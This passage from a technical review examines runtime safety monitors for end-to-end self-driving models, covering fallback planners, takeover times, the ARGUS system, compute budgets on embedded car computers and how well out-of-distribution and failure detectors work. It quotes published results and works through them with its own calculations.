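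In some scenes, a following vehicle ran into the held car. Letting the car creep forward when the road ahead was clear halved the number of such scenes. The following vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not brake, so the simulation exaggerates this danger. A direct-control model with the inertia problem may also fail to set off again after the monitor has stopped it.

### Switching to a simpler planner

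The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when a safety condition is at risk. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this architecture as a common basis for running learned controllers. AutoAgent0 uses a related design, in which a rule-based check examines the main planner's proposed paths. If the check rejects them all, a separate recovery planner produces a new path.

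Hodge and colleagues describe a version that calculates which positions the car could reach in the next few moments and switches controllers if any are unsafe. They also describe robots that use large pretrained models to choose or generate a fallback for the situation. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but the large model may also misjudge an unfamiliar scene.

A simpler planner helps only if it has better information about the danger or makes better use of the same information. If both planners rely on a detector that missed a pedestrian, switching between them does not help the car avoid that person.

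The safety layer can also interfere with good driving. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to a language-based driving model in CARLA to detect steering that conflicted with the route. The monitor never detected such a conflict in the tests, yet it lowered the driving score when the model also received more detailed scene descriptions. The layer limited the controls even without an alarm, which cut short some evasive manoeuvres. Developers should therefore check that a safety layer leaves the driving unchanged on drives where it never raises an alarm.

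### Asking a person

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from automation. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. One meta-analysis it cites found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The table gives examples from the review, with the distance a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

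| Driver and situation | Average takeover time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, urgent, alerted by light, sound and vibration | 1.95 s | 27 m |
| Younger driver, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 s | 36 m |
| Younger driver, no other task, urgent, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 49 m |
| Younger driver, reading, not urgent | 3.61 s | 50 m |
| Older driver, reading, not urgent | 4.33 s | 60 m |

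Average takeover times understate the problem because some drivers take much longer to respond. The car also needs room to stop after the driver's first input. Takeover times in real cars can be shorter. The average was 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but these drivers may have been trained and watching the road.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, associates shorter takeover times with urgent situations, with sound or vibration alerts, and with drivers who are not holding a device. Heavier traffic slowed drivers in the study behind two rows of the table, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links higher traffic volumes to faster takeovers.

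Drivers struggle with unexpected pedestrians even when they don't have to take over from automation. In *Analysis of driver reaction to a pedestrian who crosses the road outside designated crosswalks*, Paliotto, Carini and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test how drivers react to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Drivers often noticed the pedestrians late and reacted in very different ways. Their reactions were slower and less consistent in the 50 km/h scenario than in the 30 km/h one.

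A driverless car can ask a remote operator instead. The typical network delay is 150 milliseconds each way for operators in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The round trip therefore takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, plus the time the operator needs to understand the scene.

False alarms could also take up most of the remote staff's time. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each car sent one false alarm an hour and each alarm took an agent a minute to resolve, the agents would spend over 70% of their time on false alarms. None of the seven companies that US Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. All seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but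 Markey's office (2026) cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this.

### Argus

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a monitor, a switching rule and a fallback planner in one system. They tested it in CARLA with the end-to-end models UniAD, VAD and TCP.

The monitor uses a separate network to turn camera images into a top-down map of the surroundings, then predicts where everything will be over the next three seconds. It assumes that pedestrians keep their current speed and direction, and it enlarges their outlines by 50% to allow for error. It records a collision hazard if the car's predicted outline overlaps another and the predicted collision is not moving further into the future. It also checks for missed stop signals and a stalled car.

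A gate takes control away from the model when four of the last five frames contain a collision or stop-signal hazard, and returns it after 20 clear frames in a row. Requiring more frames to return control than to take it away prevents the car from switching back and forth when the danger is borderline.

While the fallback is in control, it finds a route around stationary obstacles and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle:

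acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed on an empty road, s the gap to whatever is ahead, and s* the target gap, which grows as the car approaches faster. When s is much smaller than s*, the last term dominates and the car brakes. Argus treats stop signs and pedestrians on a collision course as vehicles ahead, then uses the lowest speed from these calculations.

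The table shows results from 220 short routes designed to contain hazards.

| Model | Routes completed without a violation, alone | With Argus | Collisions per km, alone | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 10.7 | 5.2 |

Argus roughly halved collisions and more than doubled the share of successful routes. The paper's headline figure, a 150% average improvement in driving score, is less informative because it averages a 54% gain on these routes with a 247% gain on 20 longer ones. On the longer routes, scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no model completed a route.

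A test of UniAD on ten routes shows what happens when the gate requires more or less evidence.

| Hazard frames needed | Precision | Recall | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% | 67% | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

Acting on a single frame caused many needless takeovers, while waiting for eight frames missed half of the violations. There were too few routes to trust the exact percentages, but this tradeoff is what one would expect.

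Across all routes and models, precision averaged 64% and recall 94%, so about a third of the takeovers were unnecessary, even on routes full of hazards. On ordinary roads, where hazards are much rarer, that share would probably be far higher. The paper doesn't report false alarms per hour.

The collision rate also depended heavily on the fallback. On the ten routes, VAD had 8.2 collisions per kilometre when the fallback used only the basic car-following formula, and none when it also treated pedestrians and other hazards as vehicles ahead.

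In one night-time example, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. UniAD alone hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h, but with Argus it stopped in time. A car can stop from that speed in a little over two metres once the brakes are on, so the example is weak evidence about faster roads. The fallback's settings also assume braking of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on dry asphalt. The monitor took about 1.5 seconds on the test computer to process four simulated frames, which cover only 0.2 seconds of driving.

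Argus does not measure novelty, so it can respond to a man carrying a mattress only if its detector finds him. Wang and colleagues offer a formal safety guarantee, but it assumes accurate perception, the assumption most likely to fail with an unfamiliar pedestrian.

The design could suit direct-control models, although nobody has reported testing it on one. The monitor predicts the car's movement by reducing the planned path to an acceleration and a steering angle, then projecting them forward. A direct-control model outputs nearly the same information in the form of throttle, brake and steering commands. The projection would still be inaccurate if the model was about to brake.

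### A pedestrian 20 metres ahead and a bank of fog

At 50 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, that leaves less than 0.3 seconds to detect the danger and apply the brakes. Only an automatic response would be fast enough, because an average driver would not touch the controls until the car had travelled 38 metres, and a remote operator's answer would also arrive too late.

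The monitor can trigger gentle braking before it is certain of the danger. Suppose it needs half a second, or five frames, to confirm the danger. If the car does nothing during that time and then brakes fully, it needs 23 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. If it brakes gently from the first suspicious frame, at 3 metres per second squared, then fully once the danger is confirmed, it needs 19.4 metres and stops just in time. If the suspicion proves false, the car has lost about 5 km/h and can speed up again. Gentle braking can therefore tolerate more false alarms than full braking, though far fewer than 360 an hour.

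Full braking should depend on evidence about a particular place in the car's path, such as a detected person, an object that only the lidar shows, or a predicted collision. Xiong and colleagues' braking test supports acting on predicted collisions, though all of its scenarios were dangerous. A novelty score for the whole image is a poor reason for an emergency stop because an unusual building could raise it just as easily as a hazard. The score could instead lower the threshold for braking, for example from four hazard frames out of five to three when the scene is unfamiliar. Developers would have to test whether this prevents more collisions than it causes.

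Fog usually builds up over many seconds, so the monitor can use a longer window and a stricter threshold. The car should first slow gradually until it can stop within the distance its sensors cover. Braking hard would be dangerous because drivers behind can't see far either. If there is a driver, the car can then request a takeover. Liang and colleagues class a takeover as low in urgency if at least 15 seconds are available. They also warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. In fog, though, drivers can see the reason through the windscreen. If the car is driverless, a remote operator can decide whether it should continue or leave the road.

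The car should not return to normal speed after one clear second, as Argus would allow, because fog often comes in patches. It also needs a separate check for pedestrians while the fog alarm is on. If both dangers fed into a single novelty score, fog could keep that score above the threshold for an hour, and a pedestrian who appeared during that time would not trigger a new alarm. If neither the driver nor a remote operator responds, the car should leave the traffic lane before it stops, so that it does not block the next car coming through the fog.

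## Fitting the monitor into the car's computer

A monitor usually has to share the car's computer with the driving model. It adds to the processing time for each camera frame, takes up memory and draws power. A monitor that slows the driving model can cause the kind of crash it is meant to prevent, so its resource use matters as well as its detection rate.

### Car computers and running times

Researchers usually time driving models on graphics cards that would be impractical in an ordinary car. The table compares one of these, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, with the Jetson AGX Thor T5000, an embedded computer for robots and test vehicles. The figures come from *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026), which estimates how fast a rover's model would run on embedded hardware. NVIDIA sells a separate line with related chips, called DRIVE, for production cars,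 so the Jetson figures are only a rough guide to how fast a model would run in those cars.

| | RTX 5090 | Jetson AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 210 trillion | 250 trillion |
| Data read from memory per second | 1,792 GB | 273 GB |
| Rated power | 575 W | 130 W |

The Thor calculates slightly faster on paper but reads memory at less than a sixth of the speed. The rover paper estimates a model's shortest possible running time by adding up its parts:

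T = Σ max(calculations ÷ calculation speed, bytes moved ÷ memory speed)

Each part of the model takes at least as long as its calculations or its memory access, whichever is slower. For the rover's model, these minimum times add up to 108 milliseconds on the RTX 5090, which is limited by calculation, and 340 on the Thor, which is limited by memory access. The model actually took 225 milliseconds on the RTX 5090, about twice the minimum, so the Thor would probably need well over 340. On a computer limited by memory access, a monitor competes with the driving model for that access even if it runs on processor cores that would otherwise be idle.

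Power is a smaller problem. An electric car that uses 15 kWh per 100 km consumes 7.5 kW at 50 km/h. The Thor would add about 2% to that and the RTX 5090 about 8%, though the car also has to get rid of the heat.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) timed public driving models on an idle RTX A6000 workstation card. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed one of the same models on several computers and found ways to speed it up. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) did the same for two others on a Jetson AGX Orin mounted in a vehicle.

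| Model | Computer | Time per plan | After speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | RTX A6000 | 63 ms | |
| TransFuser | RTX A6000 | 69 ms | |
| DiffusionDrive | RTX A6000 | 85 ms | |
| ReCogDrive | RTX A6000 | 513 ms | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX A6000 | 959 ms | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 717 ms | 151 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson AGX Thor | 3,770 ms | 944 ms |
| SimWAM | Jetson AGX Orin | 1,710 ms | 870 ms |
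| DriveWAM | Jetson AGX Orin | 5,105 ms | 3,733 ms |

The small planners could produce ten plans a second on a workstation, but the models with a large language component could not. *FactorDrive* (2026), which reasons in several steps, needs 3.5 seconds per plan even on an H100, a data-centre processor. Alpamayo 1.5 took five times as long on the Thor, a car computer, as on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, so a planner that takes 69 milliseconds on a workstation may be too slow in a car even without a monitor.

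In simulation, SimLingo collided on 80% to 90% of routes when Huang and colleagues gave it a deadline shorter than its running time. They recommend timing a model on the car's own computer in its normal operating state, from the camera frame to the finished plan, and judging it by the time within which 95% of runs finish. On a full-size vehicle, the two models with the highest benchmark scores failed this test, and neither completed a trip.

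*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports that UniAD takes much longer than usual to process some frames. A monitor that fits into the average gap between frames may not fit when a frame is slow.

### A budget of 100 milliseconds

Suppose the camera supplies ten images a second and the driving model takes 60 milliseconds to process each. That leaves 40 milliseconds per image for the monitor and everything else. The table shows how several monitors would fit if they ran on the same processor, one after the other. The times for REDOUBT and DINO come from tests on other computers.

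| Monitor | Extra time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on the internal representation | Well under 1 ms | About 60 ms |
| REDOUBT's familiarity and risk scores | 3 to 11 ms | 63 to 71 ms |
| Features from DINO, a separate vision model | About 40 ms | 100 ms |
| Nearest neighbours among 6.5 million stored examples | About 48 ms | 108 ms |
| Ensemble of five complete driving models | 240 ms | 300 ms |
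| Dropout with 32 complete runs | 1,860 ms | 1,920 ms |

The monitor in the first row adds little computation because the driving model has already computed most of what it uses. The monitor reads a matrix of about 1 MB, which takes the Thor 0.004 milliseconds, less than the usual overhead of starting a job on a graphics processor. The nearest-neighbour search also does simple arithmetic, but it is slow because it reads 13 GB per frame.

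RiskMonitor should also add little computing time, because it is a small network that runs once after the planner. Xiong and colleagues don't report its time per frame, but with 100 road users, its four copies need roughly a billion calculations. In theory, the Thor could do these in less than 0.01 milliseconds, though overheads might raise that to about a millisecond.

Developers can reduce an ensemble's computation by having its members share the early stages. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a model that takes about 540 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre processor, including 400 to encode the images. Five complete copies would take 2.7 seconds. One encoder followed by five copies of the rest would take 1.1 seconds, about twice the original time, and all five copies would miss anything the encoder missed.

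Repeating only the final stage has the same weakness, and it also adds computing time. Xiong and colleagues repeated UniAD's planning stage ten times with dropout on 6,019 frames. Including UniAD's ordinary run, this took 19 minutes on four GH200 data-centre processors, or 0.76 seconds of processor time per frame.

Models that sample their paths at random allow a faster way to measure disagreement. After the speed-up by Li and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 needed 944 milliseconds on the Thor for one path and 1,523 for six. Measuring the spread of six paths would therefore take 61% more time than producing one path, compared with 500% more for six separate runs. It is unclear whether that spread predicts danger, since similar signals did poorly in the tests of RiskMonitor and AutoAgent0.

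Unlike a monitor that judges the plan, one that uses image features can also start before the plan is ready. In Alpamayo 1.5 on the RTX PRO 6000, image encoding takes the first 87 of the 717 milliseconds needed to produce a plan. A novelty score on those features could therefore trigger an alarm more than half a second before the plan appears.

### Delay in metres

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres a second, so every 100 milliseconds of delay costs 1.4 metres. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the stopping distance is:

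vt + v²/2a

With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the second term is about 14 metres. The table applies the formula to a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead.

| Total delay | Distance before braking | Stopping distance | Speed at the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 15.2 m | Car has stopped |
| 300 ms | 4.2 m | 17.9 m | Car has stopped |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 20.7 m | 11 km/h |
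| 800 ms | 11.1 m | 24.9 m | 30 km/h |
| 944 ms | 13.1 m | 26.9 m | 35 km/h |

The delay runs from the moment the pedestrian appears until the brakes act, and it can be nearly twice the monitor's running time. If someone steps out just after the monitor has started on an image, it has to finish that image before it can process one that shows the person. A rule that requires several suspicious images lengthens the delay further. At ten images a second, a 40-millisecond monitor can process four images in 0.34 seconds, while a 300-millisecond monitor needs 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels 17 metres.

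Delay also affects ordinary driving, especially for direct-control models. A planner's path stays useful for a while because the controller can keep following it using current speed and position readings, whereas a direct-control model's last command stays in force until the next one arrives. If the model takes time τ to produce an output and the car needs a command every δ, the newest command is based on information τ/δ steps old, rounded up. With τ = 250 milliseconds and δ = 100 milliseconds, the car acts on information from three steps ago.

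Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, measured the effect of delay on a one-tenth-scale car whose network controlled only the steering. The network took 24 milliseconds per image on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The car could still drive at its training speed when the researchers added 25 milliseconds of delay, but not when they added 50. A monitor that runs before or after the network, rather than at the same time, could easily add that much. The track was less than 80 centimetres wide, so a full-size car on a normal road may tolerate more delay.

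They also compensated for the delay by training the network to predict the steering command that the expert gave slightly later, so that each output suited the moment when it took effect. A network trained on commands from 150 milliseconds later could drive at the training speed with 99 or 124 milliseconds of computing time, but with 74 milliseconds or less it turned too early and could not complete a lap. This method therefore suits a monitor that adds the same delay to every frame better than one that runs only occasionally.

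### The Duckiebot experiments

The best evidence on monitors that share a small computer with the driving software comes from Duckiebots, palm-sized robots that drive in a model town. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a Duckiebot followed its lane towards an obstacle while a monitor checked the camera images. The monitor used the encoder of a variational autoencoder trained on images of clear lanes, so any obstacle counted as out-of-distribution. The robot stopped its motors when an image's out-of-distribution score was high.

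The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs. In the other five, the monitor scored an image taken before the collision high enough to trigger a stop, but the result arrived too late. The monitor normally took about 0.54 seconds per image. The last two images it processed before each collision both took longer, and in the worst case they took 1.2 and 1.3 seconds. The Raspberry Pi was running ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will get processor time.

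The threshold was also so low that about 20% of normal images would have exceeded it. At that speed, this means a false stop roughly every three seconds on a clear road. A higher threshold would have delayed many of the successful stops.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection on a Mobile Robot*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) moved to a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory and a version of Linux better suited to meeting deadlines. The robot now ran three programs at once: a lane follower, a detector for the rubber ducks that stood in for pedestrians, and a monitor that detected unfamiliar motion. When the researchers dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, the monitor stopped the robot.

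The monitor always responded within 800 milliseconds, and the lane follower still met its deadlines. But the object detector, which averaged 163 milliseconds when it ran alone, became drastically slower. Yuhas and Easwaran believe the processor was almost fully used and the programs had filled the memory, so the computer kept moving data to and from much slower storage.

The monitor appeared to perform well in this experiment, but adding it slowed the pedestrian-detection program. Developers should therefore time every program on the computer before and after they add a monitor. The monitor also became much slower. The versions that Yuhas and Easwaran list averaged between 44 and 70 milliseconds when run alone. A response time of 800 milliseconds was enough for a slow robot, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 11 metres in that time.

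Both robots followed their lanes with hand-written image processing rather than an end-to-end driving model. With an end-to-end model, the competition for processor time and memory would be similar, and probably worse, because the model would be larger.

### Designing the monitor and the detector together

A monitor may not make a car safer overall if it takes processor time from another safety program. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, calculated the overall effect on safety for a simulated emergency-braking system. The car brakes if an object detector reports a vehicle or pedestrian, or if a monitor reports rain heavier than any in the training images. Both programs run on a Jetson Nano, which receives an image every 250 milliseconds. If a program does not finish before the next image arrives, the computer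 discards its work and the program triggers no braking.

The calculation uses a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Without the monitor, the car fails to brake for a hazard if the object detector misses the hazard or finishes late. With the monitor, both programs have to fail:

no braking = (detector misses the hazard or is late) and (monitor is silent or late)

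Needless braking takes only one mistake:

needless braking = (no hazard and monitor raises an alarm) or (detector reports a hazard that is not there)

An alarm about heavy rain counts as needless braking if the road is clear, even though the monitor was right about the rain. Yuhas and Easwaran treat a failure to brake as three times as severe as needless braking, so the total risk is:

R = 3 × P(no braking) + P(needless braking)

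They then searched for the image sizes and thresholds that gave the lowest risk without using more processor time than the object detector had used alone.

| System | Detector's image | Monitor's image | Processor use | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, 250 ms | 192 × 192 | None | 92.5% | 0.634 |
| With monitor, 250 ms | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 92.3% | 0.210 |
| With monitor, 333 ms | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 66.5% | 0.274 |
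| With monitor, 200 ms | No workable design | | | |

The paper reports a 42.3% reduction in risk at 250 milliseconds. This is the absolute drop on the risk scale, from 0.634 to 0.210, and is equivalent to a relative reduction of 67%.

The search selected smaller images for the object detector to leave enough computing capacity for the monitor. A team designing the two programs separately might not have done this. The search also favoured a monitor that needs only an encoder, because the alternative, which rebuilds the whole image, missed too many deadlines. Allowing more time did not reduce the risk, which was slightly higher at 333 milliseconds than at 250.

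The size of the improvement depends on assumptions that would not hold on a real road. More than half of the remaining risk comes from needless braking, so the best design must be braking needlessly in over 10% of images. At four images a second, that is at least 25 times a minute. Images with more rain than the training range make up 80% of the dataset, so a rain monitor has far more to detect than it would in normal driving.

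An invented example shows how much the mix of images matters. Suppose the object detector misses or is too late to report 20% of hazards, and reports a hazard on 2% of clear roads. The monitor fails to raise an alarm on 40% of hazards and raises one on 10% of clear roads, and its errors are independent of the detector's.

| Share of images with a hazard | Risk, detector alone | Risk with monitor |
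|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The same monitor cuts the risk by over 40% in the first case but makes it nearly six times as high in the second. When hazards are that rare, the monitor would be worth having only if a failure to brake were about 800 times as severe as needless braking.

Two other choices favour the monitor. As printed, the formulas count every late result as a failure when the detector works alone, but with the monitor they count late results only if a hazard is present. The study also assumes that the two programs make independent mistakes when both finish on time, but both may well miss a pedestrian who is hard to see. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that successive images are not independent and that the result holds only if the test data contain the same mix of rare cases as real driving.

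A developer of an end-to-end model could still draw a similar fault tree, with the driving model in place of the object detector. The branch for lateness would need to change, because when a direct-control model is late, the car continues with the previous command, which might be full throttle.

### Making the monitor cheaper

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use smaller images. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) used a search program to choose the image size, the resizing method and whether to keep colour. They then applied quantisation, which stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, and timed the best candidates on the robot's computer. One monitor became 37.5% faster and kept 96.5% of its AUROC, while another became 51.2% faster and kept 99.3%.

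Those monitors looked for rain, snow and changes in brightness, which affect the whole image. Even these could be missed when the images were small. With colour images 26 pixels wide, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.82 for brightness but 0.5 for rain, no better than guessing. Shrinking the image would hide a distant pedestrian even sooner. An adult 10 pixels tall in TransFuser's 704-pixel-wide image would be less than half a pixel tall at a width of 29 pixels, the smallest size the search selected.

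A monitor for pedestrians could instead process a full-resolution crop of the road ahead, though it couldn't detect a child running in from the side until the child entered the crop. Cropping is a poor way to save time on the driving model's own images, because Huang and colleagues found that trimming the edges moved planners' paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution to the same number of pixels.

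Quantisation mainly saves memory. It helped reduce Alpamayo 1.5's memory requirement from 31.6 to 18.3 GB, but made the already accelerated model only 14% faster. The effect on speed also depends on the chip. On the Jetson Nano's graphics processor, 16-bit versions of one monitor were mostly slower than the 32-bit original.

Compressing the driving model changes its internal representation, so a monitor fitted to the original may flag ordinary streets as unfamiliar. Engineers should refit the monitor and its threshold to the exact version the car will run.

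Running the monitor only on some frames can lower the average computing time but still leave occasional long delays. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) shows this with driving models, skipping the large network on about 71% of steps and using simpler control in between. SimLingo's average time fell from 539 to 281 milliseconds. AutoMoT's median fell from 171 to 107 milliseconds, but its average rose from 139 to 155 because the steps with an update took longer.

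A monitor that takes 120 milliseconds would fit in the 100-millisecond budget if it ran on every third frame, with its work split across three 40-millisecond gaps. Running it in one piece would delay the driving model's next output by 80 milliseconds. With the work split, if someone stepped out just after the monitor had taken an image, the alarm might come 0.6 seconds later. A car at 50 km/h travels 8 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable for detecting fog but too long for a pedestrian at close range.

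Running the monitor on a separate chip removes competition for processor time, and the chip can keep working if the main computer freezes. Sending it the internal representation is easy because 512 numbers take up only 2 KB. But the chip may restrict the design. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran tried the Coral, a small accelerator that plugs into a USB port. It did not support one of the functions in their original network, so they had to redesign and retrain part of it. Response times also varied widely in one arrangement, which they attribute partly to the USB connection.

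The methods that need the most computation can run after the drive. Suppose a lightweight monitor flags 36 ten-second clips an hour. At 5 megabits a second for each of three cameras, the clips would total about 0.7 GB, which the car could upload while parked. It could also run the five-member ensemble onboard overnight, which would take 18 minutes for each hour of driving. This helps developers find unfamiliar cases to add to the training data, but it can't protect anyone during the drive itself. Developers should also save some unflagged clips at random, because they can't learn what the lightweight monitor misses from flagged clips alone.

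### What fits today

For a small driving model that already meets its deadline, scores based on its internal representation and small failure predictors such as RiskMonitor both look feasible on every frame. There is some evidence that the kind that needs the least computation works on a direct-control model. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild took 256 internal values from their steering networks and measured their distance from the values for the nearest training examples. In networks that received several frames at once, this distance separated familiar from unfamiliar driving speeds with an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91. They did not test it on unfamiliar objects.

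A separate vision model such as DINO would use up all the spare time in the example budget, so it would need its own chip or have to run less often. Ensembles of complete driving models look impractical on a shared car computer unless the networks are as small as DAVE-2. Running a complete model dozens of times with dropout is even less practical.

Alpamayo 1.5, a large vision-language-action model, takes nearly a second per plan on the Thor even after its speed-up, so the car needs something faster to monitor the road between plans. A small pedestrian detector on its own chip could do that. It would also be a better use of spare capacity than a second copy of the driving model, which might miss the same people as the first.

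## Judging whether the monitor works

Once a monitor runs fast enough, its developers have to show that it makes the car safer. To do that, they must decide what counts as a correct alarm, which researchers disagree on.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

Researchers usually test a novelty monitor on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images and measure how well its scores separate them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that this measures the wrong thing, because a monitor's purpose is to catch the model's errors, and a model can handle an unfamiliar input well or get a familiar one wrong.

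They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. If f(x) is the model's output for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the scope is:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect failure detector raises an alarm for exactly the inputs outside D, while a perfect OOD detector does so for every input from outside the training distribution, regardless of the model's output.

It is also hard to say where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. No particular step makes the photographs out-of-distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can count the network's errors at each step.

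Their experiment paired each of three collections of small labelled images with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new kinds of object, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations meant to make a network fail. With two networks, this gave 54 tests. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and counted how many of the networks' errors it would catch.

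In the tests with new kinds of object, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the networks' errors, although the networks were bound to misclassify every unfamiliar image. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. In the other tests, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so it could be much larger on a road than in a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong and every unfamiliar one wrong. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, the same detector catches 14% of the errors.

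Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were scored on catching the model's errors or on detecting OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boundaries around the model's internal values for training images, clearly caught the most errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images. A developer who picks a monitor from an OOD ranking may therefore pick the wrong one. The other five monitors used whichever threshold worked best on the test data, which weakens the comparison.

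In the same paper, fitting Outside-the-Box only to training images that the network got right raised its average recall from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Developers of a driving model could similarly leave out training frames on which the model's output was poor, so that the monitor does not learn to treat them as safe.

### The case for keeping novelty detection

Defenders of OOD detection reply that failure labels exist only for failures someone has already seen. This is a strong objection to training a monitor on labelled errors, but a weaker one against Guérin and colleagues, who fitted their monitors without any examples of failure and used labels only for testing. Still, a test on recorded failures gives no evidence about how a monitor handles a kind of pedestrian missing from the recordings. Failures are also harder to define in driving than in image classification,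 as the audit of VAD's monitors showed.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, compared both kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. Their novelty monitor rejected an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. Their failure monitor checked whether values near the network's output resembled those from correct detections. They tested both on 2,212 simulated images of 79 new runways, then on damaged copies of the same images.

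The percentages below follow from the study's results. A useful monitor should reject images on which the network is wrong more often than usual.

| Images | Network wrong, all images | Novelty monitor rejects | Network wrong, rejected images | Failure monitor rejects | Network wrong, rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 19% | 21% | 11% | 38% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 95% | 30% | 17% | 47% |
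| Mild noise | 32% | Nearly 100% | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 31% | 17% | 36% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the novelty monitor is effective on damaged images and the failure monitor much less so. But the novelty monitor caught every error in mild noise by rejecting almost every image. Within each row, it did at most slightly better than rejecting the same number of images at random. Rejecting everything makes sense in severe noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of images. In severe fog, however, the network was still right on 71%, and a car whose monitor rejected everything would hardly be able to drive.

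The failure monitor was clearly useful on undamaged images and in fog, but worse than random rejection in mild noise and medium frosted blur. This weakness supports the case for novelty detection, because the damage that misled the network also affected the internal values the monitor relied on. Combining these two monitors with a third, which checked that the aircraft was in a permitted position, caught about half the errors on undamaged images but also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider that too many for safety-critical use.

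A car's monitor should be judged mainly on how well it detects the driving model's failures, because a needless stop for a harmless novelty can cause a crash. Testers can partly answer the objection about unseen failures by withholding one kind of pedestrian at a time. For example, they could build the monitor without any recordings of wheelchair users, then test it on encounters in which the driving model fails to respond to one. A separate novelty test is still useful for choosing which recordings to add to the training data, where a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time.

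### What detector benchmarks measure

In April 2026, researchers presented a comparison of nine OOD detectors on simulated and real driving images. The detectors came from four families, based on reconstruction error, probability density, distance between features, and generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. They created the unfamiliar inputs automatically with three weather effects and four adversarial attacks. For each detector, they measured AUROC, two other accuracy metrics and running time, and they tried five thresholds.

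Distance-based detectors did best overall and varied least between tests, with density-based detectors close behind. The other two families were less reliable, especially under attack. These results are a good reason to try a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score before an autoencoder. Because the tests were based on weather, they are weak evidence about detecting unfamiliar pedestrians.

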